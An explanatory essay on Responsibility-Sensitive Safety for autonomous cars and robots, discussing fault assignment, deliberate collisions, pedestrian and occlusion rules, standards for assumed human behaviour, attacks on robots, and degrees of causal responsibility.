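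Haydon and colleagues extended the logic to junctions. Their example is a right turn across oncoming traffic in a country where cars drive on the left. Each car may be in any of several phases, and it is easy to overlook one of the many combinations, so the team wrote a program that derives the condition A automatically. In their experiments, the condition prevented collisions without making the car overly cautious.

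Junctions need their own rules. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at a junction even with an RSS software library as a safeguard. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car.

### Response times and road conditions that vary

The formula treats the response time as fixed, but a car's response time may vary. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers cars that let an outside server plan their path. This saves computing power and energy in the car but adds a delay while data travels over the wireless link.

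Suppose a car responds in 0.5 seconds with its own computer and in 1 second through the server, and needs 0.1 seconds to switch back. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second and the other figures stay the same, the minimum distance is 56.5 metres with the server and 43.5 metres if the car switches back before responding. At 50 metres, the car is too close to depend on the server but still has time to switch. Dehler and colleagues call this state "guarded", in which the car gets its own planner ready. If the gap shrinks to 43.5 metres, the car switches back and begins the proper response.

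They tested the method in simulation and on a real car, and report that it was safer than earlier ways of deciding when to use a server. In exchange, the car spends less time using the server.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance to the road and the visibility, using a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text. The rear car's braking in the formula can't exceed what the friction of the road surface allows. If a slippery road reduced it from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the minimum distance in the example would rise from 40.4 to about 59 metres. Poor visibility adds a margin of

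(d₀ + τ·v)(1 − o)^α

where v is the car's speed, o is 1 when the view ahead is perfect, and d₀, τ and α are constants. With d₀ = 2 metres, τ = 0.5 seconds and α = 1, a car at 20 metres per second with o = 0.5 would have to keep another 6 metres away.

The distance now depends on the car's perception, but a wrong estimate of friction doesn't excuse the car. This differs from Cheng and colleagues' sample rule for a robot arm, under which a sensor fault could excuse the robot. If the car mistakes an icy road for a dry one, it will follow at 40 metres and then fail to brake at 4 metres per second squared. It is responsible for the collision because the proper response requires it to achieve that braking, not just attempt it.

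## Deliberate collisions under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS does not consider intention when it assigns responsibility for a collision. It compares positions, speeds and accelerations with fixed limits, so it treats a driver who causes a collision on purpose the same as a careless driver who makes the same movements. A driver who mistakes ice for dry road is also responsible, despite having meant to stop in time.

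The table applies the basic proper response to six deliberate acts, using the same limits as before: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking between 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

| Deliberate act | Reason for the verdict | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A driver rams the car in front | The rear car had to brake at 4 m/s² or more after 0.5 s | The attacker |
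| A driver swerves into a car in the next lane | The attacker had to stop drifting sideways | The attacker |
| A driver brakes at 10 m/s² with a car 40.4 m behind, both at 20 m/s | The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s² | The attacker |
| A driver brakes at 8 m/s² with a car 30 m behind, both at 20 m/s | The rear car was already too close and had to brake | The driver behind |
| A pedestrian with a red light steps out 15 m in front of a car at 10 m/s | The car has priority and needs about 20 m to stop | The pedestrian |
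| A pedestrian standing in a residential street steps in front of the same car, also 15 m away | The pedestrian has priority, so the car had to start braking earlier | The driver |

The two braking cases show how an attacker could cause a crash without taking the blame. The attacker would look for a driver who follows too closely, then brake at exactly 8 metres per second squared. Under the basic rules, only the driver behind has done anything wrong.

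Hasuo compares reckless drivers to a comet. The safety proof for one car following another assumes that no comet will hit the front car and stop it instantly. If one did, the car behind would not be responsible for the collision, and Hasuo treats a reckless cut-in the same way. The driver behind is not responsible, whether malice, carelessness or a comet caused the event, as long as the rules allowed that driver to assume it wouldn't happen.

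### The duty to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a duty to the basic proper response. If the other driver has failed to respond properly and the car can avoid a collision with a legal manoeuvre, it must do so, even though the other driver is in the wrong.

An evasive manoeuvre must avoid the collision and leave the two cars out of danger, assuming the other car carries on as it is. It is legal if its initial acceleration satisfies the car's basic duties to everyone else and it stays within the model's limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement. A driver who could have made a legal evasive manoeuvre but didn't is also responsible, because the manoeuvre was part of the proper response.

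This changes the verdict on the front driver who brakes at 10 metres per second squared. If the car behind brakes at only 4, it needs about 5 metres more than it has, but braking at about 4.4 would avoid the collision. If the driver behind can brake that hard and doesn't, both drivers are responsible. Even if an impact stopped the front car instantly, braking at 7.3 would be enough, which is within the limit of 8.

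The duty also applies to some drivers who brake at exactly 8 m/s² to punish somebody 30 metres behind. The driver behind has already broken a rule by following too closely, so the driver in front must end the danger if they legally can. If the road ahead is clear, accelerating for about a second and a half restores the safe distance. A driver who brakes instead shares the responsibility, whether they did it out of malice or by mistake. If a car ahead makes braking necessary, only the driver behind is responsible.

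A car about to be rammed from behind may have to speed up. Suppose it is driving at 20 metres per second and an attacker approaches at 30. The situation becomes dangerous when they are about 110 metres apart, and the attacker should start braking half a second later. If the attacker stays at 30 instead, the threatened car can reach the same speed in five seconds, leaving a gap of about 80 metres, just over the required 79. The definition of a legal manoeuvre doesn't mention the road's speed limit. The threatened car must speed up or find another way out, such as changing lanes. If it is also too close to a car ahead of it, it has to brake and can't legally speed up, so the evasive duty never requires it to do both at once.

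The definition of an evasive manoeuvre is fairly exact, but it depends on a planning time that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't fix. If the planning time were three seconds, speeding up would not count as an evasive manoeuvre in the last example, because the cars would still be too close at the end of that time.

### How an attacker defeats the prediction

The car decides whether a manoeuvre will work using what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a naive prediction. Under this prediction, the other car keeps its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, brakes to a standstill and stays there. The same applies to sideways movement.

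Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are driving at 20 metres per second in neighbouring lanes. The attacker's car is 2 metres ahead of the other and drifts sideways towards it at a steady 1 metre per second. With the sideways limits used earlier, the danger begins when the cars are 1.4 metres apart. The rules allow the attacker to keep drifting for the half-second response time, so the attacker first breaks a rule when the gap is 0.9 metres. The other driver's duty to evade begins only then, 0.9 seconds before contact.

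The other car can't get out of the way sideways, because accelerating at the limit of 0.2 metres per second squared would move it only 8 centimetres. This limit can be chosen freely, and a later simulation used about 1 metre per second squared, which would let the car move 40 centimetres. But if the car brakes instead, at 8 metres per second squared, it falls back by 3.2 metres and the attacker passes about 70 centimetres in front of it.

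Braking to get away works if the attacker keeps driving at 20 metres per second. If the attacker notices and brakes just as hard 0.3 seconds later, the other car falls back by only 1.8 metres and the two collide. The other car's driver has done everything RSS requires and is not responsible.

A stricter definition could require a manoeuvre that works whatever the attacker does. Often no such manoeuvre would exist, so the driver would have no duty to evade and could drive straight on. Under the naive prediction, the driver must at least try a manoeuvre that would work against a careless driver and might work against an attacker who reacts slowly.

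The late start is harder to defend. If the two cars were exactly level, braking at the limit from a gap of 0.9 metres would not prevent the collision, so the driver would have no duty to try. Braking half a second earlier, when the danger began, would have prevented it.

The duty to third parties can also leave a car with no permitted way to avoid an attacker. If a motorcyclist is already too close on the other side, the car must not move towards the motorcyclist. The definition requires a check of duties to others only at the start of a manoeuvre, so the car has to repeat the check as it moves.

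### Pedestrians

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same kind of calculation with different limits, and who has priority depends on the place. Pedestrians have priority in a typical residential street, and cars have priority on a road with a pavement where people don't normally walk into the traffic. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the lights. A car must let a pedestrian cross, even one without priority, if the pedestrian enters the road while the car still has room to stop.

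In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' first example, a pedestrian stands in a residential street. The pedestrian might set off in any direction, so the model considers straight lines all around them. With a response time of half a second and both acceleration and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the pedestrian covers

2 × 0.5²/2 + (2 × 0.5)²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 metres

before stopping again. A car must therefore be able to stop without coming within 50 centimetres of the pedestrian.

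In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 kilometres per hour, or about 2.8 metres per second. The paper says that the same limits lead to a distance of roughly 15 metres, but they actually give

2.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 + (2.8 + 1)²/(2 × 2) ≈ 5.3 metres

or about 5 metres with the paper's own rounding of the speed to 2.7. An earlier version of the paper also gives about 15 metres, for a child running at the same speed. The error may come from forgetting to divide the last term by 4, which would give 15.3 metres with the rounded speed.

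The difference can change who is responsible. Suppose a car enters the runner's path 10 metres ahead of the runner, who does not try to stop and runs into it. If the required distance is 15 metres, the car entered too late and is responsible. If it is 5 metres, the runner had enough room to stop and is responsible, whether the runner hit the car deliberately or was looking at a phone.

The pedestrian in the table who steps out against a red light, 15 metres in front of a car, is responsible under the basic rules. If the evasive duty also applies, as the fifth common-sense rule suggests, the driver still has to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at about 6.2 metres per second squared would stop the car in time.

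The first version of the paper was much stricter with drivers. Under its rules, the car was responsible for any collision with a pedestrian unless the pedestrian ran into the side of a car that was hardly moving sideways, the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit, or the car had stopped completely. A driver could therefore be responsible for hitting someone who jumped in front of the moving car at a green light. Under the latest version, the pedestrian would usually be responsible.

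In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crossing where a pedestrian tries to get hit. A program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to train it to find likely ways to cause a collision. They then ran the program 1,000 times and used RSS to classify the car's behaviour at each moment of every run that ended in a collision.

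In most of these collisions, the car was not at fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. In another, the car braked hard and responded properly at every moment, but the pedestrian still hit its front corner. Engineers can learn little from such cases about how to improve the car, so Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour collisions in which the car had responded improperly. The program then found more useful failures, including one where sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

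These results depend on which RSS rules are used. Corso and colleagues used only the rules for distances along and across a lane, and left out those for priority. Under the rules they used, a car may drive straight on while a pedestrian approaches from the side. If the pedestrian had priority at the crossing, the car should have given way, and it would be responsible for some of the collisions in which it was "not at fault".

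### People and cars that a driver cannot see

A car can't respond to someone hidden behind a wall or a parked van. If it had to allow for every possible hidden vehicle, it could never pull out of a car park when its view was blocked, because a fast enough car might always be coming. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let drivers rule out what they call unreasonable situations.

One kind involves speed. Suppose a driver leaves a car park onto a street with a 30 km/h limit. The driver might assume that hidden cars travel at no more than 60 km/h, and must pull out slowly enough to be safe from a car at that speed. If a car then comes round the corner at 90 km/h, its driver is solely responsible under an earlier version of the paper.

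Children behind parked cars are a harder case, and the versions treat them differently. If a child might run out at any moment and had priority, a car would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, even 5 metres from the parked cars. Under the earlier version, the car is therefore not responsible for a collision if it meets two conditions. It must not accelerate once the child is visible and must brake properly after its response time, and its average speed from when the child becomes visible until the collision must be lower than the child's. A car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared after half a second is sure to meet these conditions at speeds up to 4.6 metres per second (17 km/h) when it is 5 metres from the parked cars, or 1.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away.

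Under this rule, a car that averages 2 metres per second before the collision is responsible for hitting a child who runs at 1.5 metres per second, but not one who runs at 2.7. The latest version no longer compares their speeds. It lets the driver assume that a hidden pedestrian won't run into the road, though the driver must still respond properly once the pedestrian is visible. This assumption applies equally to a child chasing a ball and an adult who hides behind a van in order to jump out.

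The other kind of unreasonable situation can lead to a collision for which neither party is clearly responsible. A yellow car follows a red one on a motorway and can't see that a blue car has stopped ahead. At the last moment, the red car swerves around the blue one. The yellow car must swerve too if it can do so legally. If a car beside it prevents this, the yellow car hits the blue one.

At 30 metres per second, the yellow car would have had to stay about 45 metres behind the red one to be safe from a hidden stationary car, even if it could brake at 10 metres per second squared. Drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets the yellow driver assume that the red car has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, so the yellow driver has broken no rule. The blue driver may not have broken one either.

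Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision happens if everyone follows the rules, including the rules about hidden road users. Their proof assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user, not a wall. In this example, the red driver broke the rules by getting too close to the blue car. A malicious driver could set up this collision and drive away without touching anyone. An investigator could still use RSS to identify the rule the driver broke, but would have to look beyond the two cars that collided.

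### When a person strikes a robot

Much of this could apply to a mobile robot. Like a car, it has a response time and a braking limit, and the rules for car parks and residential streets don't need lanes. The robot from the discussion of passive safety drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs up to 0.8 metres to stop. With Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' limits for pedestrians, it would have to start braking about 1.3 metres from a person standing still. Passive safety requires 2.2 metres because it allows for the person approaching at full speed. If the person is already walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the two stopping distances add up to 3.5 metres, close to the 3.7 metres required by passive friendly safety.

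Under RSS, a person who walks up to the robot and hits it would be responsible, because the person had room to stop and didn't. So would somebody who slowly pushes a hand against a robot arm that has nowhere to go, a case that a speed limit for people can't cover. The robot would also have a duty to evade, whereas a passively safe robot only has to stand still, even if it could easily back away. Cheng and colleagues don't say how to check whether a robot has done its best to avoid being hit, but under RSS one could check whether it had a legal evasive manoeuvre and carried it out.

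Other parts of RSS are difficult to transfer:

- **Lanes.** RSS decides who cut in from distances along and across the lane. An office or a factory floor has no such directions. An arm is worse, because its elbow and its hand may move in different directions at once.
- **Right of way.** Traffic law tells drivers who has priority at most junctions. Nothing comparable tells a person and a cleaning robot who should go first through a doorway, so somebody would have to decide, and people would have to know the rule. If people always had priority, anyone could stop the robot from working by standing in front of it.
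- **Contact.** RSS treats every contact between two road users as an accident, but some robots have to touch people to do their job.

*Tangles* (2025), a paper on collisions between people and robots, quotes a definition of physical safety that rules out only "unintentional or unwanted contact". The paper mentions assistive robots that help people get dressed. Such a robot could not put a sleeve over a standing person's arm if it had to stop 50 centimetres away from them.

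The designer could switch off the distance rule while the robot is dressing somebody, but the robot would then need another way to tell wanted contact from unwanted contact. A person who pushes an arm against the robot may be trying to get the arm into the sleeve or may want the robot to stop, and the movement may look much the same in both cases. RSS can ignore intention on the road because nobody there wants a collision as part of normal driving, but a robot that dresses people has to take into account what they want.

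RSS seems to have few, if any, published applications to robots other than road vehicles, although Mobileye has expressed interest. According to *Mobileye to acquire Mentee Robotics for $900M* (Oitzman, 2026), Mobileye announced in January 2026 that it would buy Mentee, a maker of humanoid robots co-founded by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, two of the researchers who developed RSS. Mobileye said that RSS and its other safety methods provide a foundation for defining, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in humanoids. The plan was to prepare for commercial use in structured workplaces in 2028 and to move into homes around 2030.

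In a September post, Mobileye (2026) calls RSS foundational to its safety architecture "for automotive applications". The company writes that humanoids must interact safely with people, but the post gives no safe distance, proper response or priority rule for them.

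## Who decides which human behaviour a robot must expect

To calculate a safe distance for a humanoid robot, its designer has to decide how fast people might approach it. RSS requires similar decisions about cars, and changing a single number can change who is responsible for a crash.

Who is responsible for a crash can depend on the value chosen for the hardest braking in the model. Suppose two cars drive at 20 metres per second, 42 metres apart, and the front driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared. For half a second the rear driver accelerates as much as the rules allow, then brakes at 4, and hits the front car at about 3 metres per second. If the hardest braking in the model is 8, the safe distance is 40.4 metres, so the rear driver was far enough away and, under the basic rules, the front driver is responsible for braking too hard. If the hardest braking is 10, the safe distance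 is 45.4 metres, so the rear driver was too close and is responsible for the same crash.

Whoever sets the limit therefore decides which of the two drivers has to be more careful. This choice can't come from the calculation, because the limit is one of its inputs.

### Safer assumptions and slower traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver cannot know how good the brakes of the car in front are. If the assumed limit on that car's braking is very high, the proof covers nearly every real case, but cars have to stay far apart. With no limit, drivers would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. A low limit allows dense traffic, but the proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder than the limit.

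The table shows the effect on two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, using the same figures as before for the rear car. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.4 m | about 2,400 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | about 1,440 |
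| No limit | 65.4 m | about 1,030 |

Many cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared or more on a dry road, so the first row leaves out a lot of ordinary emergency stops. The last row covers everything but allows fewer than half as many cars.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads. A good reason not to leave the choice to manufacturers is that a company that assumed gentle braking by others would get a more agile car and be held responsible for fewer collisions.

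### Assumptions from traffic law

People on the road are already required to follow traffic law, so a designer could assume that they do. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call a self-driving car legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever others do within traffic rules.

Their software checks the plans of any motion planner. In each cycle, the planner proposes a trajectory, and the software calculates every place other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It also looks for a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that branches off the proposed one and ends somewhere the car can stay safely. If the proposed trajectory could lead to a collision, or the software finds no fail-safe trajectory in time, the car follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check.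 According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, list each assumption behind the prediction separately, with its source, and add imaginary road users wherever real ones might be hidden. They tested the prediction in a BMW on four drives of 17 kilometres each in and around Munich, and recorded how often the software had to correct an assumption.

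| Assumption about others | Default | Source | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on vehicles' acceleration and braking | 8 m/s² | Physics | 0.03% |
| Limit on pedestrians' acceleration | 1 m/s² | Physics | 6.91% |
| Pedestrians' top speed | 2 m/s | Physics and ISO 13855 | 5.83% |
| Vehicles' speed relative to the speed limit | At most 20% over | Traffic law | 0.21% |
| Vehicles do not reverse | – | Traffic law | 2.01% |

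Koschi and Althoff attribute most corrections to measurement errors and incomplete maps, though some people did break the rules. The pedestrian limits still look too low. People can accelerate faster than 1 metre per second squared, and Koschi and Althoff themselves used a limit of 2 in a car park test. The top speed of 2 metres per second comes partly from a standard for factory machines, and someone running for a bus easily exceeds it.

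The speed rule is also a compromise. Traffic law doesn't permit driving 20% over the limit, but Koschi and Althoff let the user decide how much lawbreaking to expect. The list of rules comes from the law, and a designer still has to choose values such as the speeding margin.

If a road user breaks an assumption, the software replaces or drops it for that road user. For example, when it detects a car driving at twice the speed limit, it allows for speeds up to 2.1 times the limit from that car from then on. This is a fallback of the kind discussed earlier, but it begins only after the software detects the violation.

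Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports 127 driving tests on a closed site, with foam dummies as stationary obstacles and simulated moving vehicles and pedestrians. In some tests, the planner deliberately produced random trajectories that ignored an obstacle, and the software braked or swerved in time. Pek then applied the method to three situations recorded in real traffic in Munich:

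- **Turning left.** The car had to give way to oncoming traffic and a cyclist. The software held it back until the cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming vehicles. The prediction ruled out a right turn by one oncoming driver, because that driver would have come illegally close behind the car.
- **Changing lanes.** The car moved in front of a vehicle that might legally have accelerated and hit it. At first, the software kept a way back to the original lane, where the driver behind had a legal duty to keep a safe distance. The car never needed to use it.
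- **A pedestrian with a phone.** A man walked along the pavement looking at his phone, then crossed in front of the car. The car slowed down and avoided him.

Under Pek's definition of legal safety, pedestrians may not cross in front of passing vehicles, so the prediction would normally have excluded what the man did in the third test. Pek removed this assumption before the man stepped out, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. The test therefore shows that the software can protect an inattentive pedestrian once somebody has decided that it should expect the mistake.

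Even a planner that ignored all other road users caused no collisions, because the software kept correcting it. In the pedestrian scenario, the car averaged 6.36 metres per second with this planner and 6.09 with a normal one.

In Express & Star's *Researchers claim to develop concept to ensure ‘legal safety’ of driverless cars*, two British academics criticised the reliance on lawful behaviour. Noel Sharkey called it a mistake to assume that all other road users obey the rules. Ron Chrisley argued that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent collisions that this one would allow. He added that a victim's family would take little comfort from knowing that the car hadn't strictly caused the crash. Koschi and Althoff answer this kind of objection by arguing that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none.

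If a car could not assume that any pedestrian would stay on the pavement, it would have to pass those close to its path at walking pace. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement, one metre from the car's path, and might step out at 2 metres per second. The car then has half a second to stop. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 1.6 metres per second or less. If it instead assumes the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and drives at 50 km/h, it needs about 16 metres to stop once the pedestrian steps out.

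Under Chrisley's suggestion, the car could slow down less often if it slowed only for people who seemed likely to cross. But the guarantee would then depend on predicting who will cross, and those predictions can be wrong.

Legal safety also covers some deliberate attacks and excludes others. A driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared to provoke a crash stays within the assumed limits, so the car has to cope. The prediction doesn't allow for an oncoming driver who swerves into the car's lane, at least until the swerve begins. According to Inverse, the rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and amount to avoiding behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic. A designer who assumed that everyone follows that general rule would exclude every attack.

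### Turning the law into requirements automatically

Researchers also use traffic law to define the self-driving car's own duties. Rizaldi and Althoff translated some of the convention's motorway rules into formal logic, so that one could prove a car obeys them. Experts need a long time to write such translations and have to revise them when the law changes.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a language model to match each provision to the situations it applies to, such as a T-junction or roadworks. Given a new situation, the model finds the relevant provisions and derives what the car must and must not do.

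The method found about 95% of the situations relevant to a provision. About 76% of the situations it selected were correct, compared with about 40% for the next best method. Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that checks in real time whether a car is obeying the law.

These error rates would matter more if a designer used the same method to predict other people's behaviour. For example, the model might invent a ban on turning right at some junction. A car that followed the ban itself would have to take a detour, but a car that assumed others followed it would ignore everyone who might legally turn right. Jian and colleagues derive only the car's own requirements, so their results don't show that a language model could safely choose assumptions about other people.

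### Standards that name the assumption but leave out the number

A committee of engineers could choose the assumptions instead. In slides on a draft standard for self-driving cars, IEEE (2022), a professional association of engineers, defined behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Unlike legal safety, this test depends on what people do, whether or not the law allows it. In one of the draft's scenarios, for example, a pedestrian crosses against the lights.

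For each scenario, the draft lists which movements need a limit. When a car follows another vehicle, its designer must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the designer must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, how fast they can change direction and how long they take to respond. The draft gives these limits as symbols without values, so two companies could follow it and still reach opposite verdicts on the crash at the start of this section.

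IEEE (2022) published the standard, IEEE 2846, in April of that year. According to IEEE's web page for the working group, *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, has the same two limits.

IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2025) is a recommended practice that helps designers find the missing numbers. It describes methods for choosing values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops and checking whether they work. Following it doesn't guarantee safety either.

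According to the slides, regulations contained only two numerical assumptions of this kind in January 2022. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the system itself at more than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

Measurements of real people don't settle which pedestrian speed a robot must expect. In the studies that the working group reviewed, the fastest walkers reached 1.8 metres per second and the fastest joggers reached 4. The list gives 12.4 for a running jaywalker, about the top speed of the world's best sprinters. A pedestrian five metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at 1.8 metres per second and in 0.4 seconds at 12.4.

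The definition also becomes stricter as companies put more cars on the road. If people deliberately swerve into a self-driving car once every ten million driving hours, a small test fleet may never record it. A fleet that drives 100 million hours a year would record it about ten times a year, making the rate measurable. The definition sets no rate below which a designer may ignore an event.

### How fast people approach a machine

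Machinery standards give figures for human behaviour, such as the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second in ISO 13855. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ANNIE* that robots that adjust their speed according to their distance from a person rely on this standard.

Suppose an industrial robot moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, so it travels 10 cm before braking and another 20 cm while it slows down. The designer adds 20 cm for measurement errors and outstretched arms. The person keeps approaching for the full half second, which gives these separation distances:

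| Person | Speed | Distance the person covers | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| Jogging | 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Sprinting | 7 m/s | 3.5 m | 4.0 m |
| World-class sprinter | 12.4 m/s | 6.2 m | 6.7 m |

If a robot in the middle of a ten-by-ten-metre workshop allowed for people walking, it would have to stop when somebody entered an area covering about 5% of the floor. If it allowed for a person sprinting at 7 metres per second, that area would grow to about half the floor, and the robot would stop even for someone standing there reading instructions.

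A robot that measures people's speed can avoid some of these stops. If nobody can accelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared, a person standing still covers at most half a metre before the robot has stopped, so a separation distance of 1 metre is enough. For someone sprinting at 7 metres per second, the robot needs 4.5 metres. But the designer depends on a reliable speed sensor and has to justify the acceleration limit.

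The walking speed suits the industrial workplaces that ISO 10218 covers, but it is a poor guide for a delivery robot on a pavement, where children run about.

### Whether hitting a robot is foreseeable misuse

Designers must do more than account for a fixed approach speed. ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine design, also requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the designer didn't intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has almost the same definition.

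The examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to finish a job, and the behaviour of children. None is an attack by an adult, and a passer-by who punches a robot isn't obviously "using" it. On a narrow interpretation, a deliberate strike would therefore fall outside the definition.

The purpose of the rule supports a wider interpretation. Designers consider misuse because somebody might get hurt, and the injury doesn't depend on the motive. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) follows the same reasoning. Its program searches a model of a shared workplace for hazardous situations, including those that arise when people depart from the intended use. It models the worker's error itself, whether it comes from tiredness or absent-mindedness. Workers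 may make the same movement when they stumble into a robot arm as when they shove it, so a design that handles the first case will often handle the second.

The Machinery Regulation also requires designers to expect some attacks. Where the risks make it appropriate, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This clearly applies to hacking. Huang and colleagues, for example, manipulated the camera images of robots controlled by neural networks and made the robots break safety limits in more than half of the attempts on average. It is less clear whether the requirement covers somebody who pushes a robot over, because it concerns the control system.

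Whether hitting a robot is "readily predictable" depends partly on evidence that people do it, and there is good evidence that children do. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) reports that children observed in a Japanese shopping mall repeatedly blocked a robot's path and insulted it, and that some kicked or punched it.

Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2016), in *Why do children abuse robots?*, interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot in a mall. Most did it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it, and about half believed that the robot could perceive the abuse. Adults and older children rarely took part. Because the sample includes only children who had abused the robot, it can't be used to estimate what share of children would do so.

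Adults attack robots too. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to at least five Waymo robotaxis, and the company suspended service in the area. Later that year, the owner of a humanoid robot sued a livestreamer in Texas, alleging that the livestreamer had punched the robot and put it in a chokehold during a broadcast. Passers-by have also kicked and overturned delivery robots. To compare such attacks with other risks, a designer would need to know how often they happen per hour of operation, which can't be determined from these incidents.

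On this evidence, a kick from a child is readily predictable for a robot that works in a shopping mall, but much less so for one in a fenced factory. A punch from an adult is at least foreseeable for a humanoid that appears in public, especially if its owner invites people to film it.

### At fault and still foreseeable

An attack can be entirely the attacker's fault and still be something the designer should have planned for. Cheng and colleagues' proposal separates the robot's responsibility from the environment's, but that doesn't mean the designer can ignore outcomes charged to the environment. Suppose a teenager shoves a humanoid in a shop and it falls on a toddler. The teenager is at fault, but the toddler did nothing wrong, and the designer could have predicted that somebody would shove the robot.

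A fallback contract, like the one described earlier for a robot arm, can cover such cases. The guarantee that the robot will avoid contact may assume that nobody shoves it, but the robot must still limit the harm if somebody does. The acts that the fallback should cover depend on how likely they are, how badly people could get hurt and what it would cost to prevent the injury. A designer might reasonably leave out the case of somebody driving a lorry through the shop window.

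Brščić and colleagues planned for attacks without having to decide who was at fault. Their robot estimated the risk of abuse from how long people had been interacting with it, how many people were nearby and whether they were taller than about 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it moved towards a taller person or a busier area. This reduced the abuse in a shopping mall.

Designing a robot to handle one kind of human behaviour can create new dangers. A robotaxi that stops for anyone in its way protects pedestrians, but two people can trap it by standing in front and behind, with passengers inside. Stopping is then unsafe for the passengers. The designer could let the car push slowly past people who seem to be attacking it, but then it might also push past a confused pedestrian it mistook for an attacker.

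## Responsibility, causation, intention and legal liability

An attack on a robot can injure a bystander. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting on the pavement beside a cycle path when a passer-by shoves it for fun. Its brakes should lock whenever it waits, but a software fault has left them off. The robot rolls onto the path and into a cyclist, who falls and breaks a wrist.

Somebody who asks who was responsible for this could mean at least four things:

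| | Did the collision depend on them? | Did they break a rule? | Did they intend or foresee it? | Might they have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Yes | Yes | Intended the shove, perhaps not the injury | Yes |
| Robot and its maker | Yes, because the brakes were off | Yes, if the robot must lock its brakes | No | The maker might |
| Cyclist | Yes, by being there | No | No | No |

The models discussed so far mostly deal with who broke a rule. Other researchers have developed measures of how much an outcome depended on each party.

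### Degrees of causal responsibility

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when two people shove the robot at once and either shove would have been enough, because the collision would have happened without either one of them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore also count an act as a cause if it would have been decisive under somewhat different circumstances. Its degree of responsibility is

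1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that one has to change before the act becomes decisive. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0. In their own example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

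For the robot, the formula gives these results:

| What happened | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One person shoves the robot, and nothing else is wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Two people shove it at once, and either shove would have been enough | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Two people shove it at once, and it moves only because both do | 0 | 1 each |
| One person shoves it, and a fault has left the brakes off | 0 | 1 for the shove and 1 for the fault |

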